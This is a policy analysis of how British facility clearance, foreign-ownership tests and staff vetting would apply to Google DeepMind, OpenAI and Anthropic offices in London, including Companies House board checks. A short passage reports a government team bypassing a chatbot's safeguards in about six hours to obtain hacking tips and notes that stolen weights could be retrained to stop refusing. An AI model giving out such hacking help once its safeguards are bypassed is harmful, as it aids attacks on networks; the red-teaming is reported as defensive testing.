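# Applying British protective security rules to frontier AI laboratories in London

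## The London laboratories and the British security bodies

Protective security means keeping sensitive information, buildings and people safe from spies, thieves and saboteurs. Under Britain's long-standing system, officials mark government information according to the damage its loss would do, check the backgrounds of the people who handle it, and approve the company premises where contractors keep it. The system developed around defence firms, which hold secrets that belong to the state.

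Frontier AI laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, hold secrets of their own. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all have staff in London and have chosen the area around King's Cross for their main or future offices. All three are American-owned. How far the British system reaches them, and how far it should, depends on what they do in London, what a spy could take from them, and what powers the British security bodies have.

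### What the companies do in London

Google DeepMind is the oldest and largest of the three. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London, and Google bought it in 2014 for £400 million, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026). It is now based at Platform 37, a purpose-built Google headquarters at King's Cross that opened in 2026. About 4,500 people work there, and an older office nearby, 6 Pancras Square, has room for 2,500 more, according to ITPro's *Google snaps up former UK HQ amid AI-driven spike in rents*. Alessi (2026), in *We’re expanding our London home in King's Cross*, announced in November that Google planned to buy the older building too. These figures include Google staff who work on other products, such as Search and YouTube, so the number who work on Gemini, Google's main family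 of AI models, must be much smaller.

Control of that work has been moving to California. In August 2026 Google put Koray Kavukcuoglu, a long-time DeepMind leader who had moved there that year, in charge of its AI research and operations. Hassabis, who remains in London, gave up day-to-day management to become chairman. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, adds that the head of an important AI coding project also moved from Britain to California. Google says London is still an important hub, and there is no reason to doubt it. But a British official who wanted Google to change how it guards Gemini would now be dealing with a London office whose senior decision-makers are mostly in California.

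Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, is much smaller in London but growing quickly. In April 2026, a month after the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military uses of its technology, Anthropic announced new London offices with space for 800 people. Shehadi reported in *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* that the company had more than 200 people in the city at the time. Anthropic described London as one of its main research and commercial hubs outside the US. About 60 of the 200 were AI safety researchers, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026). Safety research usually matters to spies, because people who study how a model misbehaves tend to need close access to it, sometimes before its release.

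OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also had about 200 people in London in April 2026. They worked in research, engineering, policy, customer support, communications, marketing and sales, according to LBC's *OpenAI to expand UK workforce with new London site*. The company has taken an office in King's Cross with room for 544, due to open in 2027, and wants London to be its largest research hub outside the US. Its London teams contribute to its coding agent, Codex, and to the development of future models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces first permanent London office in UK expansion push*. So at least some of the London staff work on the models, which are what a foreign state would most like to have.

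Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reported from the accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary that it employed an average of 110 people in 2025. Its research and development costs were £117.8 million, up from £48.2 million the year before. The subsidiary charges that research to its parent company. The parent normally owns the results under such arrangements, though the reported figures don't show whether it does here. A British security rule aimed at the subsidiary might therefore apply to a company that does the research but doesn't own the results.

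### What a foreign state would want

The most obvious target is a model's weights. Such a model is a very large mathematical function that converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them many times, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. The developer starts with random weights, runs enormous quantities of text through the model on thousands of specialised chips, and repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to make the model's predictions more accurate. After training, anyone who has the weights and some fairly ordinary software can run the model.

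Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, but anyone who copies its weights has the model at almost no cost. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would take up one terabyte. That fits on a drive the size of a bank card, and an office connection running at one gigabit per second could send it out of the building in a little over two hours. Developers should limit and monitor such traffic, and may already do so.

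A state that stole a model's weights would avoid the cost of training and, perhaps more importantly, the developer's control. Ordinary users reach a frontier model through the company's servers, where the company can refuse requests, keep records, close accounts and repair weaknesses. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests frontier models for such weaknesses. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that one AISI team took about six hours to bypass the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and get hacking tips from it. The team then gave OpenAI its findings so that the company could fix the problem. A developer could not fix a stolen copy, which the thief could run in private and train further until it stopped refusing requests.

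The same article indicates what the thief would gain. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours.

If testers can break the safeguards in six hours, a hostile state could misuse the model by opening an account, which lowers the value of stolen weights for a one-off misuse. Stolen weights would still be useful to a state that wants to use the model thousands of times a day without the developer watching, or to keep using it after the developer has fixed the weakness. A better reason to doubt their value is that running a frontier model at scale takes a lot of advanced chips, and a stolen model loses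 its advantage as developers release better ones. Weights are therefore worth most when they are new, to a state that already has the computers.

Training methods are worth taking as well as weights. These techniques let a developer get a better model out of the same chips, and they are much smaller than weights and so much harder to guard. TechRider's *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice”*, a Romanian account of a TechCrunch story, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that some of these "algorithmic secrets" were worth $100 million and came to a few lines of code. Amodei was asking for American government help at the time, so he had some reason to pick a striking figure. His basic point still seems right, because a person can memorise a few lines of code but not a trillion weights.

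Unreleased models are another target. Mythos was on a limited, supervised release when Anthropic announced its London expansion, with some US banks among the users. A state that obtained such a model early could search other people's software for flaws before the owners could use the same model to find them.

Staff also know which experiments failed, which shortcuts worked, and what the next model will do. OpenAI's British employees cost it about £2.3 million each in 2025, mostly in share awards, which gives a rough idea of what a rival would pay for people like them. A foreign intelligence service may prefer to plant someone or pressure an existing employee. Anthropic listed such threats when it registered to sell shares to the public in October 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* highlights state-backed hackers, insiders, job applicants using false identities,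 and employees whom outsiders pressure into sharing sensitive data. Companies write these filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the list is evidence of what Anthropic thinks could happen, not of what has happened.

An office can matter to security even if no weights are stored there, because a hidden microphone in a meeting room can pick up training methods and plans. In October 2024 Anthropic said it would begin sweeping its offices for such devices, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

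### The British security bodies and their powers

Five British bodies come up again and again in discussions of how to protect the laboratories.

The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of the domestic security service MI5, advises organisations on physical security and on the risk from their own staff, but cannot require them to follow its advice.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, is Britain's technical authority on cyber security. It publishes guidance and helps organisations deal with serious attacks. It too can only advise a private company on how to protect itself.

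The Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC) is the Ministry of Defence body that clears and inspects the sites of contractors that hold classified material. It can enforce the government's standards at those sites because the contracts require them, but it has no authority over a company without such a contract.

United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV) carries out the government's background checks on people who need access to classified material. It acts when an approved sponsor asks for a check, and it cannot require a private company to submit its staff for vetting.

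AISI tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. It has no regulatory power, and developers give it their models voluntarily.

So only ISAC has anything like an enforcement role, and that role begins with a contract. AISI, which knows the laboratories best, has no such role. It has about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, works with Britain's national security agencies, and was the only government body outside the US to get access to Mythos for safety testing. Yet its researchers don't receive information about how companies train their top models. Experts whom Nature interviewed in 2026 said that AISI could not replace a regulator, according to the Romanian news outlet Mediafax. Its published testing mostly examines what a model can do if someone misuses it, rather than whether the company can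 stop someone from stealing it.

The available advice doesn't fit the laboratories perfectly either. NPSA's *Artificial Intelligence and Protective Security* (2025) is mainly for organisations that use AI tools or face attackers who use them. Some of it still applies to the laboratories. NPSA warns that generative AI makes it easier to write convincing job applications, fake supporting documents and feed a candidate answers during a remote interview, which is close to the false-identity risk in Anthropic's filing. It also recommends that organisations treat new datasets as sensitive assets, even when the source material wasn't sensitive. One could extend that advice to model weights, which are also new and sensitive assets that developers make largely from ordinary text. But NPSA doesn't do so explicitly, and companies are not required to follow the advice.

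### Whose secrets the rules cover

The central problem is that British classification rules cover the government's information, and the weights belong to the companies. The three markings, OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, apply to information that the government produces or that others hold on its behalf. If a laboratory trains a model with its own money, on data it gathered itself, the weights have no marking, even if they are among the most valuable things a foreign spy could find in London.

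The Ministry of Defence's guidance page *Industry Security Assurance Centre*, updated in April 2026, shows how much depends on the government acting first. A company cannot apply on its own for a Facility Security Clearance, which lets one of its sites hold material marked SECRET or above. It needs a sponsor and a classified contract. Even with a contract, the special security duties take legal effect only when the ministry tells the contractor in writing which parts of the work are sensitive, normally in a security aspects letter but sometimes in an equivalent contract clause. A contractor that breaches the letter's terms can face prosecution under the Official Secrets Act.

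This works well enough for a firm that builds submarine parts. The government wrote or paid for the specification, knows which details are secret, and can list them. With a frontier model, the government would have to list the secret details of something it didn't make and, judging by what AISI is told about training, doesn't fully understand.

A classified contract wouldn't necessarily bring all of a laboratory's models under government security rules. Suppose a ministry hired one of the London laboratories to adapt a model using SECRET reports. The contract's security aspects letter would surely cover the reports. It would probably also cover the adapted model's weights, since a model can sometimes reveal what it was trained on. But unless the letter named the original model, which a foreign state would want most, that model would have only the security the laboratory had chosen for itself,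 even if the ministry's reports were kept in a guarded room.

The weights still have some legal protection, because the National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to take trade secrets on behalf of a foreign power. But the Act does not require the company to make theft difficult. The protective rules themselves would not apply without a change, such as a department naming the weights in a contract, ministers deciding to treat some models as classified, or Parliament creating a separate duty for AI developers.

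Some people would rely on voluntary agreements and expert advice to protect the laboratories, some want binding security requirements, and some would leave the matter to the American parent companies and the US government. Their disagreement depends on four questions: where the weights and the computers that run them are, whether British classification levels match the threat to weights, what happens when American and British orders conflict, and whether a security clearance from one country counts in the other. The question of conflicting orders became pressing in June 2026, when the US barred foreign nationals, including a company's own staff, from two models.

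## What it takes to clear a London site for classified material

If a government department wanted one of the London laboratories to adapt a model at King's Cross using SECRET reports, the laboratory would first need a Facility Security Clearance (FSC), formerly List X status, for the building where it planned to keep the reports. The Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance for UK Defence Suppliers* (2023) sets out the conditions. Version 1.4, from March 2024, appears to be current. The ministry's *Industry Security Notice (ISN)* (2010), which lists its notices to contractors, still included the notice on this policy after an update in June 2026.

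The ministry wrote the policy for defence firms. Other departments approve their own suppliers against the same government-wide standard, so the Home Office, for example, would handle approval for a Home Office contract. The Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC) handles approvals for the ministry's own contracts and those of international defence organisations.

A company needs clearance only if it will keep material marked SECRET or above, or an ally's material marked CONFIDENTIAL or above, on its own premises. If the laboratory's staff read the reports only inside a government building, they would need vetting, but their office would not need clearance.

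### From sponsor to inspection

A company cannot apply for clearance itself, so the process starts with a sponsor, which the ministry calls a contracting authority. The sponsor can be a British department or agency, an overseas government that has a security agreement with Britain, or an international organisation such as NATO. A company that already holds clearance can also sponsor a subcontractor if the department that awarded the main contract agrees.

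The sponsor often talks to possible suppliers before it invites bids. At that stage it cannot send an uncleared company anything marked above OFFICIAL, though it can show such material to the company's staff on government premises once they have passed the right checks. It must also explain, at least provisionally, which parts of the work will be sensitive, so that the company can estimate the cost of protecting them.

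A company doesn't need clearance to bid, and departments are not allowed to favour bidders that already have it. Dstl, the ministry's defence research laboratory, also gives them no preference, and sponsors a site only once the supplier has won the work. An AI laboratory that has never done defence work can therefore bid on the same formal terms as an arms manufacturer, but the manufacturer probably already has the secure rooms, and the laboratory would have to include their cost in its price.

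If a bidder needs to hold SECRET papers to write its bid, ISAC can grant the site provisional clearance after background checks. The sponsor can also ask for an assessment of the building.

The rules are stricter for subcontractors. A laboratory might well become one if a defence firm wanted to build the laboratory's model into a larger system. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Subcontracting or Collaborating on Classified UK MOD Programmes* (2026), a cleared firm cannot pass SECRET material to a subcontractor that has only provisional clearance. The cleared firm applies on form F1686, where it has to name the subcontractor's parent company and every company that holds more than a fifth of the subcontractor's shares or loan capital. It also has to give each director's place of birth, present and past nationalities, and addresses over the previous five years. An American-owned laboratory would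 therefore have to explain its ownership at the start.

The department chooses a supplier, ISAC gives the site full clearance, and only then may the department award the contract. The ministry uses this order to avoid an apparently circular requirement, in which a site needs a classified contract to get clearance and the company needs clearance to get the contract.

The chosen company first completes the Government Industry Security Assurance form, which ISAC uses to start checks with other organisations on the company's competence and reliability. ISAC also appoints a security adviser, who reviews the site's physical security, management and procedures and tells the company what to improve. Most advisers cover a region, and London is grouped with south-east England, according to the Ministry of Defence. Clearance is free, but the company pays for any building work, equipment or reorganisation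 needed to meet the standard.

Once the site is ready, ISAC writes to tell the company that it has clearance and informs the local Special Branch and the police's counter-terrorism security advisers. If the checks raised concerns about the company or its directors, ISAC first weighs the risk, consults other authorities and records its reasons for granting or refusing clearance. It may have to withhold those reasons from the company on national security grounds, so a laboratory could lose a contract without learning whether the problem was its American owner, one of its directors or something else.

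The adviser visits again after the contract is signed and before any work above OFFICIAL starts. This time the adviser compares the threats to the site with the value of what it will hold, and may ask for extra measures such as structural changes, new barriers or detection systems.

After that, ISAC inspects a site that holds SECRET material every two years and one that holds TOP SECRET material every year. It also repeats its checks whenever the company's ownership or executive board changes. An AI laboratory could replace most of its computer systems in the two years between visits. The policy partly addresses this by requiring the company to report security-related changes immediately, including changes to its IT and accommodation.

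The rule on accommodation would soon affect the London laboratories, because OpenAI and Anthropic both plan new offices. Each clearance covers one site, so clearance for a laboratory's current office would not carry over to a new one.

A company that breaks the rules risks financial penalties, losing its contract or clearance, and, in serious cases, prosecution.

### Who has to be British

The company must have a legitimate reason to keep classified material on its premises, be registered at Companies House, Britain's register of companies, and have enough British people in senior positions.

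At least half of the company's board, or of its "UK Management Board", must be British nationals who legally live in the UK. British dual nationals count, subject to any restrictions. A British director living in California does not count, nor does a French director living in London. If exactly half qualify, the chair must be British and have a casting vote. The ministry may insist on a British majority if the contract concerns critical national infrastructure or the site will hold a particularly large amount of classified material.

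The option of a UK management board could matter a lot to an American company, which could set up a British committee and leave its legal board unchanged. But the Ministry of Defence doesn't define "UK management board", and it still holds the board of directors responsible under the contract for the security of government material. The committee might satisfy the nationality rule but have little authority over those directors.

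Three people also have to be British or dual nationals and pass government vetting:

- The board-level contact is a member of the board who is responsible for security.
- The facility security controller is an employee who manages security at the site from day to day.
- The personnel security controller is an employee who decides which colleagues to put forward for vetting.

One employee can do both controller jobs, so a company could meet these requirements with two people. It must also name an employee to oversee cyber security, but the policy sets no nationality condition for that job. This seems odd for an AI laboratory, where the person in charge of cyber security might have more influence over the security of the weights than anyone in the other required jobs. The company must also obtain Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA), which is approval of how it manages its vetted staff.

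The nationality rules for clearing a site apply only to the people in charge, so they don't require half of the laboratory's researchers to be British. Vetting determines which of the other staff can see classified material.

### The test for foreign ownership

Section 15 of the policy covers foreign ownership, control or influence. A supplier is under such ownership, control or influence when a foreign interest has direct or indirect power to decide matters affecting the supplier's management or operations in a way that may be contrary to the UK's national security interests. The power counts even if no one has used it.

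ISAC has to consider five factors:

- any evidence of economic or government espionage against the UK
- any record of unauthorised technology transfer, or of enforcement action over it
- the type and sensitivity of the material the site will hold
- the nature and extent of the foreign control
- how much of the company a foreign government or other party owns or controls

The first two factors concern conduct, and they apply to the foreign interest's government as well as to the company and its owner. An American parent would probably do well on them, since the US is among Britain's closest security partners. It would do badly on the last two, because a parent that wholly owns a subsidiary has about as much control over it as a company can have. The factors have no published weights or pass mark, so the result depends on ISAC's judgement.

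The definition of foreign influence also leaves a lot to judgement. An American parent clearly has power over its British subsidiary, but it is harder to judge whether it might use that power against British interests. Before 2026 many officials might have thought this unlikely. Then the American order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two models, even those who worked for the company that made them. A parent that obeyed such an order could cut off its British staff, or a British department, without any ill will towards Britain. I expect ISAC to take that possibility seriously.

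Foreign-owned suppliers can still be cleared, and section 15 makes specific provision for them. The main safeguard is the same rule that half of the board must be British nationals living in the UK. ISAC must also assess the board to ensure that a foreign owner cannot exert influence within the organisation. Read literally, this requirement would exclude every wholly owned subsidiary, since the owner can nearly always replace the directors. The ministry presumably means that the British directors must be able to keep the owner away from the classified work, which is more achievable.

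Once a site has clearance, the company must tell ISAC and the contracting authority about changes in who controls it, in advance if possible. These include any change to the board and any purchase that would take a foreign holding to 5% or more of the company's stock. The 5% rule works better for a British company with many shareholders than for the laboratories. Investors in Anthropic or OpenAI normally buy shares in the American parent, so a large new investor could arrive without any change in who owns the British subsidiary's stock. That investment would then fall under the company's broader duty to report anything that may affect its security status.

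Clearance also affects anyone who wants to buy the company. The ministry treats cleared suppliers as "critical suppliers to government" under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which allows ministers to examine and block deals that could harm national security. In this and certain other sensitive sectors, a buyer must get approval before acquiring more than a quarter of a company's shares or votes. Artificial intelligence is also one of these sectors, so some of the laboratories' British companies may already be covered.

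The Act came too late to apply to Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014. If Alphabet, Google's parent, sold the company, ministers could attach conditions to the sale, including security measures. But while a laboratory's owners stay the same, critical supplier status gives ministers no new power over how it guards its weights.

### What the public record shows about the three companies

Only government and cleared firms can find out whether a London laboratory already has clearance. The fact that a company holds clearance is marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, a label for the more sensitive information within the OFFICIAL tier. The company may tell only government personnel and other cleared suppliers, and may not mention its clearance in advertising or publicity. The ministry says publicity would reveal what kind of material a site holds and make it a more attractive target.

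This rule is sensible for a missile factory, but it makes clearance much less useful for reassuring the public about AI. If a laboratory promised to get its London office cleared, voters and journalists could not check whether it had done so.

The boards are easier to examine, because directors' nationalities and countries of residence are public. DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British company that does research for Google, has two directors. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* lists one as an Irish national living in Ireland and the other as an American living in the US. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, which the company approved in July 2025, names the same two people. Neither counts towards the required half, and gaining British citizenship as well would not change that, because neither lives in the UK.

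The American takeover only partly explains why the company fails the test. Just before Google took over in January 2014, only two of the company's six directors were British, so it would have failed then too. The register shows no British director since June 2016.

Google could easily fix the nationality problem by replacing one of the two directors with a British resident or by adding two British residents to the board. Either change would make the board exactly half British, so the chair would have to be British too.

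It is less clear whether the change would matter much. Companies House records that another British company, DeepMind Holdings Limited, has at least 75% of the votes in DeepMind Technologies and the right to appoint and remove its directors. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND HOLDINGS LIMITED (12181850)* lists an Irish director living in Ireland and the same American who sits on DeepMind Technologies' board. These directors could remove any British directors whom ISAC had relied on. But a change of directors would have to be reported and could put the clearance at risk, which gives the British directors some protection only while the group wants to keep its classified work.

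British directors might also know little about the research. DeepMind's accounts describe a board that delegates operational decisions to managers. The managers inform the Alphabet board about matters such as research collaborations and compliance, and the group shares that information with the British directors. This is normal in a large group, but ISAC would need to know that the directors responsible for SECRET material could give orders to the people handling it.

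According to DeepMind Technologies' accounts, other Alphabet companies employ its entire workforce. The ministry expects a supplier's security controllers to be the supplier's own employees, so on a strict reading DeepMind Technologies has nobody it could appoint. It also had only £176,000 of tangible assets at the end of 2024, a year in which it earned £1.3 billion from research for the rest of the group, so other Google companies must own most of the equipment its researchers use. A department would have to work out which Google company it was dealing with before it could decide whose board to examine.

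Google UK Limited would not be an obvious improvement. Companies House's *Company Overview for GOOGLE UK LIMITED (03977902)* lists an Irish director living in Ireland and the same American who sits on DeepMind's board. But Google has a separate British company for public-sector work, and a January 2025 copy of Companies House's *GOOGLE CLOUD PUBLIC SECTOR* entry lists one British director living in the UK and one Irish director. That board is half British, so it would meet the condition if the British director chaired it with a casting vote. The entry does not connect this company with the development of Gemini, but it does suggest that Google could assemble a suitable board if it wanted the contract.

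OpenAI's British company, OpenAI UK Ltd, also has two directors. Companies House's *Company Overview for OPENAI UK LTD (14367667)* lists an American living in the US and a company registered in Delaware. A company cannot be a British national, so neither director counts as one. Endole's *Openai UK Ltd*, a commercial copy of the register from January 2026, lists the same two directors and a single shareholder. CorpSignals' *Openai Uk Ltd*, another commercial copy, shows no new director in filings up to March 2026.

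Unlike DeepMind Technologies, OpenAI UK has employees of its own, so it could appoint its own security controllers. It would still need a British board member to act as the board-level contact.

*Company Overview for ANTHROPIC LIMITED (14604577)*, from Companies House, shows that Anthropic's British company has been registered since January 2023. The register lists directors on a separate page, so the overview does not show whether the company meets the board test.

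The table compares the ministry's conditions with these records. "Cannot be known" means that the information is secret or that companies do not have to publish it.

| Condition | DeepMind Technologies Limited | OpenAI UK Ltd | Anthropic Limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor and a contract at SECRET or above | Cannot be known | Cannot be known | Cannot be known |
| Registered at Companies House | Yes | Yes | Yes |
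| Number of directors | 2 (July 2025) | 2 (January 2026) | Not in the overview entry |
| British directors living in the UK | 0 | 0 | Not in the overview entry |
| Half of the directors British and living in the UK | Not met | Not met | Open |
| Half of a UK management board British and living in the UK, if there is one | Cannot be known | Cannot be known | Cannot be known |
| British board member as security contact | None among the recorded directors | None among the recorded directors | Open |
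| British security controllers | Cannot be known; no employees of its own | Cannot be known | Cannot be known |
| Foreign ownership | American parent; ISAC would have to judge | American parent; ISAC would have to judge | American parent; ISAC would have to judge |
| Clearance already held for a London site | Cannot be known | Cannot be known | Cannot be known |

The records show that the legal boards of Google DeepMind and OpenAI would not qualify as they stood. This doesn't prove that the companies have no cleared sites in London, since either might rely on a UK management board, and Google might use a different subsidiary. The changes the boards need are small, and either company could probably make them within weeks. The judgement about foreign control would be harder, and Companies House filings can't settle it.

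### What clearance would leave unprotected

Even if one of the laboratories made those changes and ISAC cleared its London office for the SECRET reports, the clearance would not cover the company's original model unless the security aspects letter listed it.

The template security aspects letter in the Ministry of Defence's *Security Aspects Letters and Contractual Security Conditions* (2026) covers material that the government passes to the company and material that the company produces during the work, so it does not cover a model that the laboratory trained beforehand. The ministry's standard conditions for OFFICIAL material go further and state that they do not restrict a supplier's use of documents it generated outside the contract, subject to other people's intellectual property rights. Those conditions don't govern SECRET material, but they show how the ministry normally treats what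 a supplier already owns.

The same notice includes an example that applies fairly well to AI. A radio transmitter might not be classified, while its operating frequency is SECRET. During manufacture, the company needs to protect only the components that would reveal the frequency. Once the company has assembled the transmitter, all of it becomes SECRET.

A model adapted with SECRET reports resembles the assembled transmitter because it could reveal the reports. The original model, which contains nearly all of the expensive training, resembles an ordinary component because it predates the reports and reveals nothing about them. This reasoning therefore gives no ground for classifying the original model.

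A department could try to solve this by naming the original model in the letter, but the company would probably refuse. If the weights of a commercial model became SECRET, the company would have to protect every copy to that standard, including those serving ordinary customers around the world. Suppliers may challenge a letter that imposes "unacceptable or impracticable obligations", and this one would surely do so.

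A letter naming an unreleased model might be more realistic. But the ministry requires a separate letter for each contract, and changing a letter means amending the contract. Each time the laboratory trained a successor, the department would have to act again to give the new model the same protection.

The laboratory could decide to protect its own models to the same standard. The Ministry of Defence says the baseline controls can also protect a supplier's own assets, technology and expertise. A cleared laboratory would already have a secure area, vetted staff and an adviser, so the extra cost of moving some weights into that area might be modest.

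The inconvenience might be too much for a laboratory. The Ministry of Defence rarely permits remote work on SECRET material. A foreign colleague who needs access to protected information at a cleared site must have an official request approved beforehand, and the ministry normally asks for 20 working days' notice. A laboratory that applied similar rules to its own weights would be asking researchers in London and California to give up the way they usually work together. Some might accept that for a particularly dangerous model. They would be unlikely to accept it for everything, and ISAC could not make them, since its authority comes from the contract.

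Clearing a site would still help protect the rest of the building. Guards, access controls and a security controller who knows the local police hinder any intruder, whatever they have come to steal. Staff who have had security briefings may be quicker to notice a stranger's suspicious approach. These benefits are incidental, and the measures do much less to stop a hacker who never enters the building.

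The protection would also cover only the cleared site. If Google obtained clearance for Platform 37, the nearby office at 6 Pancras Square would need its own. Neither clearance would cover Google's offices in California or the data centres where its models run. A thief needs only one copy of the weights and can take it from the least secure of these places.

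## Vetting laboratory staff and who could sponsor it

The British government clears people separately from buildings, so even a laboratory with no cleared site in London could have vetted employees.

A laboratory might want its staff vetted so that officials could speak more openly to its security team about foreign spies, and so that it could feel more confident about the researchers who can access its model weights. The rules support the first aim fairly well but do little for the second, because a researcher who accesses the company's own model isn't accessing government material.

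### The levels, from baseline to Developed Vetting

Everyone with access to government information starts with the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS). The employer carries it out, and it is similar to the checks a careful company already makes when hiring. The UK government's *National security vetting* guidance, last updated in September 2024, describes BPSS and the formal clearances above it. The table leaves out a separate check for airport staff.

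| Level | Main checks | Access it allows | Formal review due | Target time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSS | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | OFFICIAL; SECRET only exceptionally, under supervision | Not a formal clearance | None; the employer does it |
| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) or Level 1B | BPSS, a questionnaire, company records, all convictions, MI5 records | Posts close to people, sites or information at risk from terrorists | 10 years; 5 for contractors without a cleared site | 25 days for CTC |
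| Security Check (SC) | The CTC checks, plus credit history | Regular access to SECRET; occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | 10 years; 7 for contractors without a cleared site | 25 days |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | The SC checks, plus a full review of finances, a long interview and interviews with referees | Regular access to TOP SECRET | 7 years | 95 days |

SC is mostly a search of records. An official interviews the applicant only if the search raises a concern that the papers can't resolve.

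Developed vetting (DV) is much more intrusive. The interview usually lasts about three hours, is normally held by video, and covers loyalty, family, money, drug use, political views, foreign travel and hobbies. UKSV, the government's vetting service, looks for anything that would make the person easy to bribe or blackmail.

The two rarer levels are Enhanced SC, which adds an interview and a financial review for certain sensitive posts, and Enhanced DV, which covers the very few posts that need more assurance than DV gives.

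SC would be enough for most of a laboratory's security staff. The main exception is anyone who needs to see TOP SECRET codeword material, which is restricted to people on an approved list and requires DV even for a single document. Some of the best intelligence on foreign hackers is probably codeword material, so a laboratory might want one or two people with DV.

Government recruiters commonly look for about five years of UK residency for SC and ten for DV, but these are rules of thumb. The government's description of the vetting levels sets no number of years and mentions residency only under BPSS, where it may affect the checks.

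Applicants are expected to have lived in Britain for some time because the checks depend heavily on British records. British police, credit agencies and MI5 have hardly any records on someone who moved from California last year, so a clean result reveals little about that person. This is a problem for laboratories that recruit worldwide.

#### How long it takes

On 29 February 2024, UKSV was completing 96% of CTC and SC cases within 25 days, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary questions. It was then completing 93.48% of new DV cases within 95 days, but only 13.78% of renewals, according to another answer on the site. The government expected renewals submitted from April 2024 to meet the target.

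Ministers have disclosed less since then. In November 2025 the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis was asked for average processing times but gave none (Parallel Parliament, *Vetting*, 2025). In December he said that UKSV had consistently met its targets since April 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2025). In April 2026 he again said that UKSV was meeting its targets, but declined to give the longest recent wait, saying that such details could prejudice national security (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2026).

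UKSV can meet its targets even if some people wait much longer. DV can take more than six months, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. A laboratory should probably plan around the targets for SC and allow much more time for DV, especially for people who have lived in several countries.

DV is also under review. In April 2026 the Prime Minister asked Sir Adrian Fulford, a retired judge, to examine it after a controversy over the vetting of Peter Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington. Parallel Parliament's *Public Appointments* (2026) shows that the review covers cases in which departments overrode UKSV's recommendations. UKSV carries out the checks, but the department is accountable for the appointment and any risk it accepts.

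### Who can ask for a check

A researcher at Anthropic could not apply for SC without a sponsor. According to UK Security Vetting's guidance for applicants, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, the sponsor must first confirm that the person's role requires clearance and that the employer has completed BPSS. The applicant receives the security questionnaire only after this confirmation.

The sponsor also owns the clearance and must tell UKSV when the person leaves or no longer needs it. If the researcher moved to OpenAI, the clearance would transfer only if OpenAI had a sponsor willing to take it over and a role that justified it.

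The simplest sponsor is a department that has given the laboratory a classified contract. The department could sponsor the engineers who work with its SECRET reports, the staff who guard those reports, and perhaps a manager who needs to see the whole project. It would have no obvious reason to sponsor a researcher who works only on the laboratory's next commercial model.

AISI, or its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is in some ways a more natural sponsor because it already works with the laboratories. If AISI wanted a laboratory's biologists to help it test a model against classified information about weapons, they would clearly need access. But a voluntary test of a company's own model doesn't by itself require anyone at the company to see classified material. The department would have to define specific roles that require access, probably in a contract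 or secondment agreement, and accept responsibility for the people in them.

Like any other department, the Ministry of Defence could sponsor staff working on its own contracts. A defence contract has the further advantage that it can allow the company to become a sponsor itself.

#### When the company is the sponsor

A company that wants to sponsor its own people needs Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA). The UK government's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA)* (2021) requires the company to be registered at Companies House, manage its vetted staff from the UK, and have a genuine need to supply vetted workers for classified contracts. The company must also have at least 20 vetted people, or expect to within three years.

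To sponsor its own staff for vetting, a laboratory must have a contract with the Ministry of Defence, an allied equivalent or an international defence organisation, or be in the supply chain of the ministry or an allied equivalent. A laboratory whose only classified work was for the Home Office or AISI would not qualify, so the Home Office or AISI would have to sponsor its staff.

A laboratory could obtain IPSA without having an office cleared, because IPSA doesn't require the company to keep classified material on its premises. The nationality rules are also lighter than those for clearing a site. At least one director must be a British national living in the UK, although the department may sometimes ask for a British majority on the board. That director is responsible for personnel security. Both the director and the personnel security controller, a British employee who runs the system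 day to day, must hold at least SC.

DeepMind Technologies and OpenAI UK had no British directors on record, so each would need to appoint one. The new director and the controller would then need clearance before the company could sponsor them, so under the policy the contracting authority sponsors the first few people. ISAC also checks the whole board, including any directors who live in California.

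IPSA then requires the company to assess which roles carry the most risk, watch its vetted staff for suspicious behaviour and signs of vulnerability to coercion, set rules for their foreign travel, and record incidents. The company must report to ISAC every year and have a fuller assessment every three years. It must also report the appointment of anyone who isn't British to a position that could influence its vetted staff, which might include a new head of security in San Francisco.

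An approved company may sponsor someone for vetting only where there is a genuine and confirmed need, and it must record the justification in its register. In its annual return, which the Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance Accreditation and Ongoing Assurance Guide* describes, the company reports how many vetted people are between contracts or working on contracts that don't require vetting. A laboratory that put its commercial researchers through SC would have to account for them there. The government can withdraw IPSA at any time, and the company has no right of appeal.

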